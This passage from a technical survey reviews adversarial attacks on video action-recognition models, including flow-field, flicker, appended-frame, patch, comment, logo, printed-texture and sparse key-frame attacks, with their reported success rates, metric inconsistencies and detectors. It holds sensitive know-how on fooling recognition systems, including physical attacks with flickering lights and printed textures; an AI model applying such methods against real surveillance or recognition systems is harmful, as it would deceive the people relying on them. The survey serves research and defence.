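An attack can add a pattern without optimising it. FeatureFool, which Tang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a feature map, an image of the details that a network relies on to recognise a class. They find the frame with the most motion in an unrelated video and trace the class score back to the pixels that raised it, discarding negative contributions along the way. They then multiply the map by 0.4 and add it to every frame of the video under attack.

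On UCF101, the attack fooled C3D on 70% of videos when it used the map from the frame with the most motion, but on only 53% when it used the map from a random frame. The choice of source video made almost no difference.

The attack changes the video more than many noise attacks allow, although Tang and colleagues call the result barely perceptible. Those noise attacks have a budget of 8/255, meaning no value can change by more than 8 steps, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB. Tang and colleagues report six average PSNRs, one for each combination of two models and three datasets. Five of them are between 28.6 and 30.0 dB, so at least some of the altered videos must exceed that budget.

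### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

A spatial transformation moves pixels. The attacker gives each position $(h, v)$ in the new frame a small displacement $(\Delta h, \Delta v)$, and these displacements together form a flow field. The pixel at $(h, v)$ then takes its colour from the point $(h+\Delta h, v+\Delta v)$ in the original frame. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software resamples the frame by blending the four nearest ones:

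$$\hat{x}(h,v) = \sum_{q} x_q\,\big(1-|h+\Delta h-h_q|\big)\big(1-|v+\Delta v-v_q|\big)$$

Here $x_q$ is the colour of the pixel at $(h_q, v_q)$, and closer pixels get more weight. Because the result varies smoothly with the displacements, a white-box attacker can optimise them using gradients, as with noise.

Moving pixels within a blank wall changes nothing, but at an edge between values of 50 and 200, a shift of half a pixel produces a value of 125, a change of 75 steps. That is more than nine times the 8-step limit in VCR-Bench, even though the edge has hardly moved. Attacks that move pixels therefore tend to use other constraints. StAdv, an image attack from 2018, penalises differences in movement between neighbouring pixels so that the picture bends smoothly instead of breaking up.

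DeepSAVA, the 2021 attack by Mu and colleagues, combines a flow field with noise:

$$\hat{X} = \mathcal{S}(U, X, M) + N \cdot M$$

The mask $M$ selects the frames to alter, $\mathcal{S}$ moves their pixels according to the flow field $U$, and $N$ is the noise added afterwards. The attack updates $U$ and $N$ together by gradient descent, normally for at most 100 steps, to increase the classifier's error while keeping SSIM high.

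Mu and colleagues tested the parts separately on 200 UCF101 videos of 40 frames each. They altered the first frame in most tests and the first four frames in one. The table shows the success rates, averaged over ten runs.

| Victim model | Frames altered | Noise only | Transformation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 1 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 47.6% |
| Inception-v3, frame by frame | 1 | 42.5% | 63.9% | 68.9% |
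| Frame network plus recurrent network | 1 | 52.8% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
| Frame network plus recurrent network | 4 | 91.3% | 91.9% | 93.0% |

The combination did best in every row, but the gain depends heavily on the model. On I3D, it succeeded almost five times as often as noise alone. On the recurrent model, the differences are so small that the margins of error overlap.

Part of the gap on I3D may also arise because the two versions minimise different measures. The noise-only figures are almost identical to those that Mu and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper for Sparse, the 2018 attack by Wei and colleagues. If Sparse was the noise-only version, that version used the $l_{2,1}$ norm instead of SSIM.

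A further experiment suggests that the measure does matter. Mu and colleagues gave Sparse and DeepSAVA up to 500 steps each on I3D, with both altering only the first frame, and fixed the permitted change in advance:

| Limit on the change | Sparse (noise) | DeepSAVA (both) |
|---|---|---|
| $l_{2,1}$ of at most 0.08 | 40.5% | 48.1% |
| $l_{2,1}$ of at most 0.1 | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| SSIM of at least 0.98 | 8.1% | 16.6% |
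| SSIM of at least 0.94 | 12.9% | 66.2% |

Combining noise with moved pixels succeeded five times as often as noise alone under the looser SSIM limit, but noise alone did as well under the looser $l_{2,1}$ limit. The advantage of moving pixels can therefore disappear when a pixel norm sets the limit.

The VCR-Bench results from 2026 even seem to reverse the ranking. Across the benchmark's models, StAdv succeeded on only 9.6% of videos, compared with 93.0% for I-FGSM. However, the two tests differ in at least three respects:

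- **Goal.** DeepSAVA needed any wrong class, while Plinskiy and colleagues describe their attacks as targeted.
- **Frames.** DeepSAVA altered one frame out of 40, so noise had few values to work with. The attacks in VCR-Bench work on whole clips.
- **Budget.** Mu and colleagues capped the number of steps and penalised low SSIM. Plinskiy and colleagues allow 20 steps and state a limit of 8/255 for white-box attacks, which would leave StAdv very little room to move a strong edge.

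StAdv also adds no noise, so it corresponds to DeepSAVA's transformation-only version, not the full attack. Neither test shows which type of change is stronger in general.

### Flicker

The flickering attack by Pony and colleagues shifts the colour of each whole frame, so a 90-frame clip has only 270 numbers to set. The attack penalises the size of the shifts and how much they change between frames, and it can also cap the largest shift.

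Pony and colleagues tested whether the specific flicker pattern matters by comparing a trained pattern with random flicker. They trained one pattern for all videos on about 20,000 Kinetics-400 videos and tested it on 5,000 others. The random flicker jumped between the trained pattern's lowest and highest values. With shifts of up to 20% of the pixel range, the trained pattern fooled I3D on 93.0% of videos and the random flicker on 48.0%. With shifts of up to 5%, the figures were 26.2% and 12.2%.

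The trained pattern clearly works better than random flicker, which still succeeds about half as often at both strengths. A success rate for a large, visible change is therefore hard to interpret without a random change of the same size for comparison.

### Extra frames at the end

In the appended-frame attack by Chen and colleagues, only the added closing frames carry noise:

$$\hat{X} = [\,X,\; \Delta + E\,]$$

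Here $\Delta$ is the plain closing title and $E$ is the noise, whose $l_\infty$ norm is bounded. In the paper's example, the plain title leaves the label "bench press" unchanged, but adding the noise changes it to "surfing".

In white-box tests on six convolutional and recurrent models in 2019, this attack fooled 95% to 100% of UCF101 videos. Noise on the original frames worked about equally well but had to be stronger, with an average change of 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.02 to 0.14 on the added frames. Chen and colleagues think the shared title makes videos of different classes look more alike to the classifier, which moves them all closer to a class boundary. Three title designs gave similar results, so the exact wording and layout seem to matter little.

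The method is weaker when the attacker wants the classifier to output one particular class. Against one version of I3D, its targeted success rate on UCF101 was 27.4%, while adding noise to the original frames reached 84.6%. On three of the other five models, the two methods' success rates were within half a percentage point of each other.

Researchers disagree about whether viewers would notice the added frames. Chen and colleagues expect most people to take them for a normal ending. Mu and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison because they consider an added frame more visible than a change to an existing one. The answer probably depends on the setting, because a closing title is normal in an uploaded clip but would look odd in security camera footage.

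### Borders and patches

A patch attack replaces part of the picture. If the mask $m$ is 1 where the patch $P$ covers the frame and 0 elsewhere, the altered frame is

$$\hat{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot P$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the arrays value by value. The limits are the area and position of the patch, and its colours are usually free. A border attack works in the same way with a mask along the edge of the frame. Some versions put the border around the outside of the picture, so they cover nothing.

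Lo and Patel compared four kinds of change (noise, a rectangle, a border and scattered pixels) on the same network and dataset, using frames of 112 by 112 pixels. They also trained the network on attacked videos to see whether resistance to one kind of change would carry over to others. The last two columns show the network's accuracy after training on videos attacked with noise or with rectangles.

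| Attack | Permitted change | Share of frame | Accuracy, normal training | Trained on noise | Trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | every value, up to 4 steps | 100% | 3.3% | 49.0% | 12.5% |
| Scattered pixels | 100 pixels, any colour | 0.8% | 8.4% | 67.1% | 17.6% |
| Rectangle | 30 by 30 pixels, any colour | 7.2% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 69.0% |
| Border | 10 pixels wide, any colour | 32.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 54.0% |

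All four attacks nearly destroy the accuracy of a normally trained network. The differences between them can't be used to rank the attacks, because each attack has its own limit, and a wider border or stronger noise would change the order.

The effects of training are more informative. A network trained on noise also resists scattered pixels but has almost no resistance to rectangles and borders. Training on rectangles has the opposite effect. Lo and Patel conclude that noise and scattered pixels form one family, and rectangles and borders another.

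Their data include an exception, however. A network trained on borders classified 80.5% of videos correctly under the border attack but only 3.9% under the rectangle attack. A defence tested on one kind of change may therefore give no protection against another, even within the same family.

### Comments and logos

A patch attracts less attention if it looks like something viewers expect. On some video sites, viewers' comments scroll across the video as it plays. *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (2021) uses such comments as the perturbation. An image-captioning model writes the text from the video's first frame. A reinforcement learning agent then chooses each comment's position and transparency, using the victim model's output as feedback. If several versions fool the model, the attack keeps the one that covers the least of the salient regions.

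With four comments per video, the attack succeeded on 79.2% of videos while covering 7.3% of the picture, and needed about 7,000 queries on average. With two comments, it covered 4.1% and succeeded on 68.3%. With six, it covered 10.0% but succeeded on only 73.3%, so covering more of the picture does not always help. One likely reason is that each extra comment gives the agent more positions to search within the same query limit. When Tang and colleagues tested this attack in 2025, it fooled C3D and I3D on 70% to 76% of videos from three datasets.

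Small patches struggle with targeted attacks. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, illustrate this with PatchAttack, which fools image classifiers on more than 99% of ImageNet pictures when any wrong class counts but reaches a chosen class on only about 10%. Their own attack tries to put more information about the chosen class into a small area, in three steps:

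1. Starting from a small random image, the attack adds square blocks of colour until the classifier assigns the image to the chosen class. It collects several such images as style references.
2. An agent picks a logo, a style reference and a position, then redraws the logo in that style and places it on the video. Its reward depends on the classifier's confidence and on the logo's size and position.
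3. If the video still does not get the chosen label, a random search adds further square changes.

On UCF101, HMDB51 and two versions of Kinetics, Tang, Cao and colleagues report better results than earlier patch attacks, both targeted and untargeted.

### A new style for the whole video

The logo attack builds on *StyleFool*, a 2022 attack that restyles the whole video. Style transfer keeps the content of a picture but takes its colours and textures from a reference image. StyleFool uses four penalties, rather than a limit on how much each pixel changes, to keep the content recognisable, match the reference style, smooth each frame and keep neighbouring frames consistent. For a targeted attack, the reference image carries features of the chosen class, so the restyled video is already close to that class. A black-box search then makes the remaining changes.

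This head start saves queries. *StyleFool* needed 43% fewer than V-BAD, the 2019 method of Jiang and colleagues, and 83% fewer than another attack, H-Opt. *StyleFool* had a favourable user study, but Tang, Cao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *StyleFool*, argue that recolouring everything can give objects unrealistic colours, so they restyle only a logo.

### Why one budget cannot cover both aims

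A white comment crossing a mid-grey background changes the pixels it covers by about 127/255, so it exceeds a budget of 8/255. A budget that allows comments would have to permit any colour over about 7% of the frame. That budget would also allow Lo and Patel's rectangle of glaring noise, which covers 7.2% of the frame but looks like a fault in the picture rather than a comment.

The gap also appears in PSNR, which measures how close a video is to the original. In the 2025 tests by Tang and colleagues, videos with comments had average PSNRs between 14.6 and 18.0 dB, at least 12 dB below the minimum that an 8/255 budget guarantees. By this measure the comments distort the video heavily, but viewers rarely have the original to compare it with.

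Added frames cause a different problem, because there is no original frame to subtract. Chen and colleagues measure the noise relative to the plain closing title, so their figures of 0.02 to 0.14 leave out the title itself. They acknowledge that a count of all the pixel differences would be very large. In the published version of the paper, they describe the aim more generally, as finding a video that is close to the original in a "perception space" but far from it in a "semantic space". This definition covers both faint noise and closing titles, but it gives researchers no number to use as a common limit.

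When a change is meant to look ordinary, it is more useful to measure the area it covers and how much important content it hides. Viewers also have to judge whether the result looks normal in its setting. When a change is meant to be invisible, the better test is whether people can tell the altered video from the original.

Some kinds of change can belong to either group, depending on their strength. A flicker made for one video can be very faint, but Pony and colleagues concede that people may see a flicker strong enough to work on every video. They hope viewers will not associate it with an attack.

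### Attacks in front of the camera

All the attacks described so far alter a video file, but a physical attack alters the scene being filmed, so the attacker no longer controls the camera angle, the lighting or when a clip begins.

Pony and colleagues produced their flicker with a colour-changing LED bulb. They set the bulb's normal brightness to about half its maximum so the pattern could both brighten and darken the room. They also calibrated the bulb's colours to the camera and smoothed the pattern, because the bulb cannot change colour instantly. In one demonstration, I3D labelled a person ironing as "drawing" while the light flickered. The label changed after a delay, because the classifier first had to fill its 90-frame window. A pattern designed to work on any scene also fooled the classifier, but it was visible.

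In October 2026, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, tested printed textures against more recent models. The attacker prints one round pattern and sticks it to an object, and the pattern then has to work however the object and camera move. Frame $t$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-M_t)\odot x_t + M_t \odot \mathcal{W}_{H_t}(\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the texture. $\mathcal{W}_{H_t}$ redraws it with the position, size and perspective it has in that frame, and $M_t$ marks the part that no hand or other object covers.

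A texture that helps the attack on one video can hurt it on another, so the optimisation has two stages. The first makes the model's internal features more similar across attacked videos and less similar to those of the clean videos. The second lowers the probability of the correct class and gives more weight to videos in which the texture looks small.

To test action recognition, Xia and colleagues first inserted the texture digitally into unseen videos from Something-Something V2, a dataset of people handling objects. The texture fooled V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, on 34.7% of the videos the model had classified correctly. For InternVideo2, another large pretrained model, the figure was 25.7%. A plain black disc fooled them on only 5.6% and 2.9%, so most of the effect comes from the pattern rather than from covering part of the object.

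Accounting for movement made the attack much more effective. In a related task, predicting a person's next action in a kitchen, the texture had an average success rate of 41.1% on unseen videos across three models. When Xia and colleagues instead optimised it at a fixed position in the centre of the frame, the rate fell to 6.6%.

They then printed the texture and filmed it on real objects. The printed texture fooled V-JEPA 2 on 28.2% of videos in action recognition and 32.1% in action prediction, compared with 23.1% and 28.6% for a standard method of making printed patches. These differences are small, and the tests may have used few videos. The percentages would fit as few as 39 videos for recognition and 28 for prediction, in which case the texture fooled the model on only two more videos in the first test and one more in the second. The texture fooled InternVideo2 on 50.0% of the real-world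 recordings, but they added it digitally in that test, so the result does not show that a printed texture would work as well.

These rates are far below those of digital noise, but a printed texture covers only part of one object, and the attacker never alters the video file.

### Does the change survive compression?

Videos are usually compressed before they are stored or sent, which can weaken an attack. Compression software, called a codec, saves space by discarding fine, low-contrast detail. Faint noise consists largely of such detail, so compression can remove much of it. An attack that shifts edges slightly is more likely to survive because the edges remain strong.

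Mu and colleagues claim that frames altered only by noise may stop fooling the classifier after compression, while DeepSAVA's spatial transformation is "well preserved" and makes the attack immune to "short video compression". They mention experiments but give no success rates, codec, compression level or number of videos.

The claim is plausible but uncertain. DeepSAVA combines its transformation with noise, and on I3D its success rate dropped from 47.6% to 30.0% without the noise. Compression that removes the noise might cause a similar drop. Many codecs also store a frame mainly as differences from neighbouring frames. DeepSAVA usually changes a single frame, which adds to those differences, and strong compression may remove some of them.

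Newer work does not settle the question. VCR-Bench includes JPEG compression as a defence, but its published comparison of defences has no results for it. The comparison does cover Gaussian blur, which also removes fine detail, and I-FGSM's success rate fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. However, Plinskiy and colleagues let attacks take the defence into account where possible, so this result shows how well an attack can work when it is designed with the blur in mind, not whether ordinary noise survives blurring.

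Xia and colleagues simulated several kinds of image damage and found that their texture, a bold pattern on an object, stayed fairly effective under JPEG compression but weakened under heavy blur. This is weak evidence about how faint noise or small displacements would hold up. JPEG also compresses each frame separately, unlike most video codecs. To test DeepSAVA's claim, researchers would need to compress noise-only and transformation-only versions of the same videos with the same codec, at several quality levels, and count how many still fool the model.

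## How much of the video does the attack alter?

An attack can alter every frame of a clip, a few frames or only one, and within a frame it can alter every pixel or only a few. Researchers usually restrict an attack to save computation and make the change harder to notice. The restriction does save computation, but it may not make the change harder to notice, because an attack limited to fewer frames or pixels usually has to alter them more strongly.

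### Two kinds of sparsity

Suppose a clip has $T$ frames of $W \times H$ pixels, and an attack alters $L$ frames and $P$ pixels in total. Then

$$\text{temporal sparsity} = 1 - \frac{L}{T} \qquad\quad \text{pixel sparsity} = 1 - \frac{P}{T \cdot W \cdot H}$$

Both formulas give the share of the clip that stays clean, so a high value means the attack alters little. Wei, Zhu and Su introduced the temporal version for video attacks in 2018. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based Jacobian Computation* (2022) uses both and calls the pixel version "spatial sparsity".

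Sparsity is easy to misread, and the literature has not defined it consistently. It usually means the share of frames left unaltered, but *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) uses the share of frames that are altered. An attack on one frame out of 40 has a sparsity of 97.5% by the usual definition and 2.5% by this one.

Pixel sparsity and temporal sparsity can also differ. If an attack changes one whole frame of a 16-frame C3D clip, both are 93.75%. If it changes 100 pixels in every frame, as one of Lo and Patel's attacks did, pixel sparsity is 99.2% but temporal sparsity is zero.

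### Masks and penalties

An attacker can fix the temporal sparsity in advance by choosing which frames to alter and using a mask to set the perturbation to zero in all the others. An $l_{2,1}$ penalty instead penalises each additional altered frame, so the optimisation pushes the perturbation of whole frames towards zero, and the resulting sparsity differs from video to video.

Wei, Zhu and Su used both an $l_{2,1}$ penalty and a mask. In one of their examples, the penalty alone left almost no perturbation in the last 20 of 40 frames. When they used the mask to restrict the attack to the opening frames, they switched to an ordinary $l_2$ penalty, because the $l_{2,1}$ penalty would have removed the perturbation from some of those frames too and weakened the attack. The mask also cut the time for one optimisation step from 2.85 seconds with all 40 frames to 0.09 seconds with a single frame.

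A newer method, from *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), alters small patches in selected frames until the label changes. It then undoes the alterations one at a time, starting with the least important, for as long as the label stays wrong.

### A missing denominator

Wei, Zhu and Su tested how few frames their attack needed to alter on UCF101, against a classifier that combines a frame network with a recurrent network. The first four columns of the table show their results. The last two convert the mean absolute perturbation (MAP) into the average change within an altered frame, in steps on the 0–255 scale, under two readings of their formula.

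| Frames altered, of 40 | Temporal sparsity | Success rate | Reported MAP | Change per altered frame, if MAP covers altered frames only | Change per altered frame, if MAP covers all 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 100% | 0.0698 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 0.6145 | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 90% | 91.8% | 1.0504 | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 59.7% | 1.9319 | 1.9 | 77 |

The formula divides by "the number of pixels", which may or may not include those in unaltered frames. For the attack on a single frame, the result is 1.9 steps if they are included and 77 if they are not, a difference of a factor of 40. A change of 1.9 steps is practically invisible, while 77 steps is nearly a third of the range from black to white. The formula also treats each pixel as a set of three colours. If it adds their changes together, the 77 steps become about 26 per colour, which is still more than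 three times the common budget of 8.

Wei, Zhu and Su write that the altered frames look the same as the originals to human eyes, which is consistent with averaging over only the altered frames. On that reading, the one-frame attack changes the video less in total than the attack on all 40 frames. If the average covers the whole video, the one-frame attack's total change is 28 times that of the 40-frame attack. The same four numbers can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether altering fewer frames reduces the total change.

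If the average change is 0.07 steps, as in the first row, at least 86% of the colour values must change by less than half a step. Saving the video with ordinary whole-number colours would round those values back to the originals, so the attack might no longer succeed 100% of the time.

Later papers have similar problems. Wei, Chen and colleagues describe the limit in their 2019 Heuristic attack as a mean over each pixel in the video, but apply it to the selected key frames. The 2022 superpixel paper explicitly averages over the whole video, yet reports a MAP of 9.76 for an attack that changes about 800 pixels of a C3D clip. At C3D's usual frame size, a 16-frame clip has 200,704 pixels, so even turning 800 black pixels white would give a mean of only about 1 step per colour, or 3 with the colours added together. The reported figure makes more sense as an average over the altered pixels or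 frames.

### How one altered frame affects the others

In a recurrent network, an altered early frame corrupts the memory that the network uses to process later, clean frames. Wei, Zhu and Su call this propagation.

To demonstrate this, they altered only the first eight frames of four videos and checked the network's label at every frame. The labels stayed wrong long after the altered frames had passed. In one video, however, the last four labels were correct again, so the effect can fade.

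They also replaced the recurrent part with average pooling, which averages the features of all frames and has no memory. With the first 20 of 40 frames altered, the attack fooled the pooling model on 87.3% of videos. It fooled a basic recurrent network on 95.2%, and LSTM and GRU networks, which are designed to retain information for longer, on 100%. This supports the idea that memory helps the attack. But the pooling result also shows that an attack on half of the frames can mostly succeed without memory, since those frames make up half of the average.

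Disturbances may not spread this way in other architectures. In a 3D convolutional network, each filter covers a few neighbouring frames, so a disturbance spreads forwards and backwards in time as it passes through the layers. How far it spreads depends on the size of the filters, their weights and how many positions they skip. In a video transformer that compares patches across frames, one altered frame can affect all the others within a single layer, but only as much as the learned weighting allows. A success rate measured on a recurrent network therefore doesn't predict the rate on either type.

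### One frame against 3D convolutional networks

In 2020, Hwang and colleagues ran a white-box gradient attack on one frame at a time, using 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos and three convolutional models. The frame's position strongly affected how well the attack worked. In I3D and SlowFast, every fourth frame was far more vulnerable than the frames in between.

They traced the pattern to the design of the networks:

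- **I3D** receives 32 frames. Its first layer looks at five frames at a time and moves forward two frames per step, and the next layer keeps only every second result. The 32 frames thus become eight sets of features. The first layer's average weights for its five frames were 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so a single frame dominates each set.
- **SlowFast** has two branches. One takes all 32 frames and the other takes every fourth frame. The vulnerable frames are exactly the eight that enter both branches.
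- **ir-CSN** skips no frames in its early layers and treats them fairly evenly. It had no such pattern, but all its frames were quite vulnerable. With changes of up to 16 steps, even an attack on its least vulnerable frame succeeded on 75.4% of videos.

Hwang and colleagues then attacked only the most vulnerable frame of each model. The table shows the success rates under four limits on how much any colour value could change, along with the results of their own test of the 2018 attack by Wei, Zhu and Su.

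| Victim model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 2018 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

Altering one frame is enough to fool these models, even without a recurrent memory. The comparison with the 2018 attack is less informative because the table omits the size of that attack's changes.

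Other experiments also show that altering a single frame can be enough. Mu and colleagues report success rates of 99.5% to 100% on I3D when DeepSAVA alters only one frame. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a one-frame attack cut accuracy from 100% to 0.4%, almost the same as the 0.3% left by a gradient attack on every frame.

That paper also found that changing the order of the perturbations over time usually ruins an attack, and proposed shuffling frames as a defence. But in the 2026 tests by Plinskiy and colleagues, which let attacks take the defence into account where possible, shuffling lowered the success rate of I-FGSM only from 93.0% to 92.8%. I-FGSM alters all frames, so the result may not apply to attacks that depend on altering one particular position. None of the 14 attacks in VCR-Bench is a key-frame attack,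 and its metrics do not include sparsity, so there is still no shared test of sparse attacks on recent models.

A single-frame perturbation can also work on many videos, but it has to be stronger. Hwang and colleagues trained one on 1,500 videos with a limit of 32 steps, and it fooled each of the three models on more than 80% of 1,000 new videos. One frame is not enough when the attacker does not know where a clip begins, so Hwang and colleagues altered four frames in every 32, spaced so that one always falls in a vulnerable position. This attack fooled I3D and SlowFast on over 70% of videos, but it reduced temporal sparsity from 96.9% to 87.5%.

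### A few pixels instead of a few frames

Pixel-sparse attacks leave most of each frame untouched. Li and Wang, in *Universal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, built a single perturbation that changes 1% of a video's pixels and works across many videos. It reduced the accuracy of a 3D convolutional network to 5% or less on UCF101 and HMDB51. Li and Wang describe the changes in a sparse attack as larger and perceptible, unlike the small, imperceptible changes that a dense attack makes to every pixel.

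The superpixel attack from 2022 selects pixels separately for each video. It first groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels, which leaves far fewer gradients to compute. It then finds patches where a change would raise the score of a wrong class and lower the others, and alters a few pixels inside them. With white-box access, it needed to alter only hundreds of pixels, and it fooled the classifier on every video in three of four combinations of model and dataset. In the fourth, C3D on HMDB51, it succeeded on 96% of videos.

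Changing only a few pixels can still alter many frames, because the most useful pixels are often in different frames. The black-box version of this attack changes only a few thousand pixels of the whole clip but can alter up to nine of 16 frames, so its temporal sparsity (the share of frames left unaltered) can fall to 43.75%.

Some attacks alter only certain regions of certain frames. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) presents such an attack on models that process driving videos together with text. The attack alters only the frames that best match a description of the video and, within them, only the areas where an object detector finds something.

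### Is a sparse change harder to see?

Hwang and colleagues tested whether people notice a single altered frame, which might pass too quickly to see or might stand out as a flash. Fifteen participants watched an original video and its altered version for three seconds each and were asked whether they noticed a difference. The 48 altered videos covered every combination of four originals, three victim models and four attack strengths.

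Participants easily noticed the flickering attack but rarely noticed the one-frame attack. They reported a difference for the one-frame attack even less often than for pairs of identical videos, which were included to check for false reports. But when they saw the altered frame as a still image for two seconds, they often spotted the stronger perturbations. An attack that is invisible during playback may therefore be obvious to someone who pauses the video or checks it frame by frame.

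This is good evidence for weak changes to one frame, although the test was small and covered only changes of up to 16 steps. The version that works on many videos needed 32 to 64, and the 2018 attack may have used more than that, so the result doesn't support claims about either.

Permitting a stronger change does not always reduce the number of frames an attack alters. The iterative attacks in the 2018 optical flow study, which targeted classifiers that use estimated motion between frames, needed to alter only two to three frames on average. When the permitted change grew, one version of the attack needed steadily fewer frames, as expected, while the other mostly used more.

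Comparisons between different attacks are mixed too. *TenAd* (2025) states that key-frame attacks, such as Heuristic, perform better than V-BAD, the attack on all frames by Jiang and colleagues. The 2025 measurements by Ramesh Babu and colleagues tell a different story. These are their UCF101 results for four black-box attacks:

| Attack | TSM: MAP | TSM: success | C3D: MAP | C3D: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
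| V-BAD (all frames) | 6.0 | 84% | 6.8 | 75% |
| Heuristic (key frames) | 6.0 | 40% | 6.3 | 30% |
| Sparse (key frames) | 3.4 | 58% | 3.0 | 42% |
| AstFocus (key frames and regions) | 3.4 | 96% | 4.0 | 90% |

Heuristic altered the videos about as much as V-BAD but succeeded less than half as often. The attack listed as "Sparse" made smaller changes than V-BAD but also succeeded considerably less often. AstFocus made smaller changes than V-BAD and succeeded more often. Restricting an attack to a small part of the video can evidently make it more efficient, but only if that part is well chosen.

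Sparsity may also make an attack less likely to work on models other than the one it was built on. In *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) built perturbations on a model trained on UCF101 and used them to attack one trained on Kinetics-400. Adding a sparsity penalty reduced the success rate from 32% to 27%, and a stronger penalty reduced it to 25%.

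The experiment shows that this penalty caused the drop, but it can't show that altering fewer frames was the reason. The penalty applied to individual pixel values rather than to whole frames, and it made the total perturbation up to 19% smaller. It also required an attack with several steps, which Gupta and colleagues found to transfer worse in this setting than a one-step attack.

### Do detectors miss sparse attacks?

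Wei, Zhu and Su expected attacks on a few frames to be hard to detect. For software that compares neighbouring frames, the opposite may be true. Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, compute a "transition frame" for each frame $X_t$:

$$X_t^{tr} = \frac{X_{t-1} + X_{t+1}}{2} - X_t$$

A transition frame is the average of a frame's two neighbors minus the frame itself, which removes most of the static background. If only frame $t$ carries a perturbation $E$, its transition frame contains $-E$, and the transition frames on either side contain $E/2$. If every frame carries the same perturbation, it cancels out, so a perturbation in a single frame stands out more than a constant one.

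Thakur and Li trained a detector on transition frames with random noise added, rather than on real attacks. On UCF101, it flagged 92.9% of videos in which the 2018 attack had altered nine of 40 frames, and 88.3% of videos in which a generator-based attack had altered every frame. To avoid false alarms, the detector counts a video as attacked only if it flags at least three frames. An attack on one frame might therefore go undetected unless the detector also picks up the weaker traces in the neighbouring transition frames.

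*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) tested a detector that compares groups of inputs instead of single ones. The detector measures how widely the classifier's internal features vary within a group and how they respond to added noise, then checks whether a suspect group differs from a clean one by more than chance. On small images with 10 to 100 altered pixels, it detected the attacks almost every time. For video, it treated the 40 frames of a clip as a group and detected 81.5% of sparse attacks with no false alarms.

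The video test covered only 65 videos from two UCF101 classes and did not include an attack on all frames for comparison. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the effects of perturbations adding up across many frames. In their image tests, attacked images made up at least 20% of a group. One altered frame in a 40-frame clip is only 2.5% of the frames, so an attack on a single frame could well go undetected.

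## How are the frames to alter chosen?

An attack that alters only some frames has to pick them. If it alters $k$ of a clip's $T$ frames, it looks for the best of $\binom{T}{k}$ subsets:

$$\min_{M}\;\Big[\min_{E}\;\mathcal{L}(E,M)\Big] \qquad M\in\{0,1\}^{T},\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T}M_t=k$$

The inner minimisation is an ordinary attack in which the attacker keeps the mask $M$ fixed and adjusts the perturbation $E$ to lower the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The loss falls as the classifier's error grows and rises with the size of the perturbation. The outer minimisation compares masks. It has no gradient because each frame is either in the subset or out of it, so the attacker must either run a separate attack for each mask or estimate with less computation how well that attack would work.

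A 40-frame clip has 780 pairs of frames and 91,390 sets of four. In their tests, Mu and colleagues took about 70 seconds per video to attack all 40 frames one at a time. Trying every set of four at that pace would take about 45 hours per video, so every practical method examines only a small fraction of the possible sets.

### Fixed positions

Altering the same positions in every video takes the least computation. In 2018, Wei, Zhu and Su altered the opening frames, which suits a recurrent network. Hwang and colleagues found that every fourth frame is especially vulnerable on I3D and SlowFast, so an attacker who knows the model can choose one of those positions and reuse it. But a fixed position cannot adapt to the content of a video, such as a dive that lasts only a few frames.

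### Leaving out one frame at a time

The 2019 Heuristic attack by Wei, Chen and colleagues adapts the choice to each video by querying the victim model. It starts from a second video $\hat{x}$ that belongs to another class. Adding the full difference $p=\hat{x}-x$ to the original $x$ produces the second video, so the label is wrong from the start. The attack then works backwards:

1. It restores one original frame, submits the result to the model, and records the top label and its probability. It repeats this for every frame.
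2. It sorts the frames for which the label stayed wrong. If the model is still very confident in the wrong label, the attack can probably do without altering that frame.
3. It restores frames in this order, one after another, and checks the label each time. If the label stays wrong, it measures how large a perturbation the remaining frames need. It accepts the restoration if that perturbation is below a set limit, or if it is smaller than before.

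The limit strongly affects how many frames the attack alters. In a trial on 30 UCF101 videos with 16-frame clips, the attack without a limit altered 2.6 frames on average and changed the altered pixels by an average of 8.0. With the limit that Wei and colleagues chose for their untargeted tests, it altered about 12 frames and the average pixel change was 4.0, so the "key frames" in their main experiments make up most of the clip.

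Ranking frames separately can also be misleading. Suppose frames 3 and 4 are nearly identical, and the label stays wrong as long as the attack alters either of them. Restoring either one alone leaves the label wrong, so both look dispensable. The third step partly corrects this. Once the attack has restored frame 3, restoring frame 4 would bring back the correct label, so frame 4 stays altered. But the attack restores frames in only one order, and another order could lead to a better subset.

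### Ranking frames by their gradients

With white-box access, the attacker can rank all the frames in a single pass through the network. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection*. For a frame network combined with a recurrent network, the weight of frame $k$ is

$$w_k=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_k^{ij}}$$

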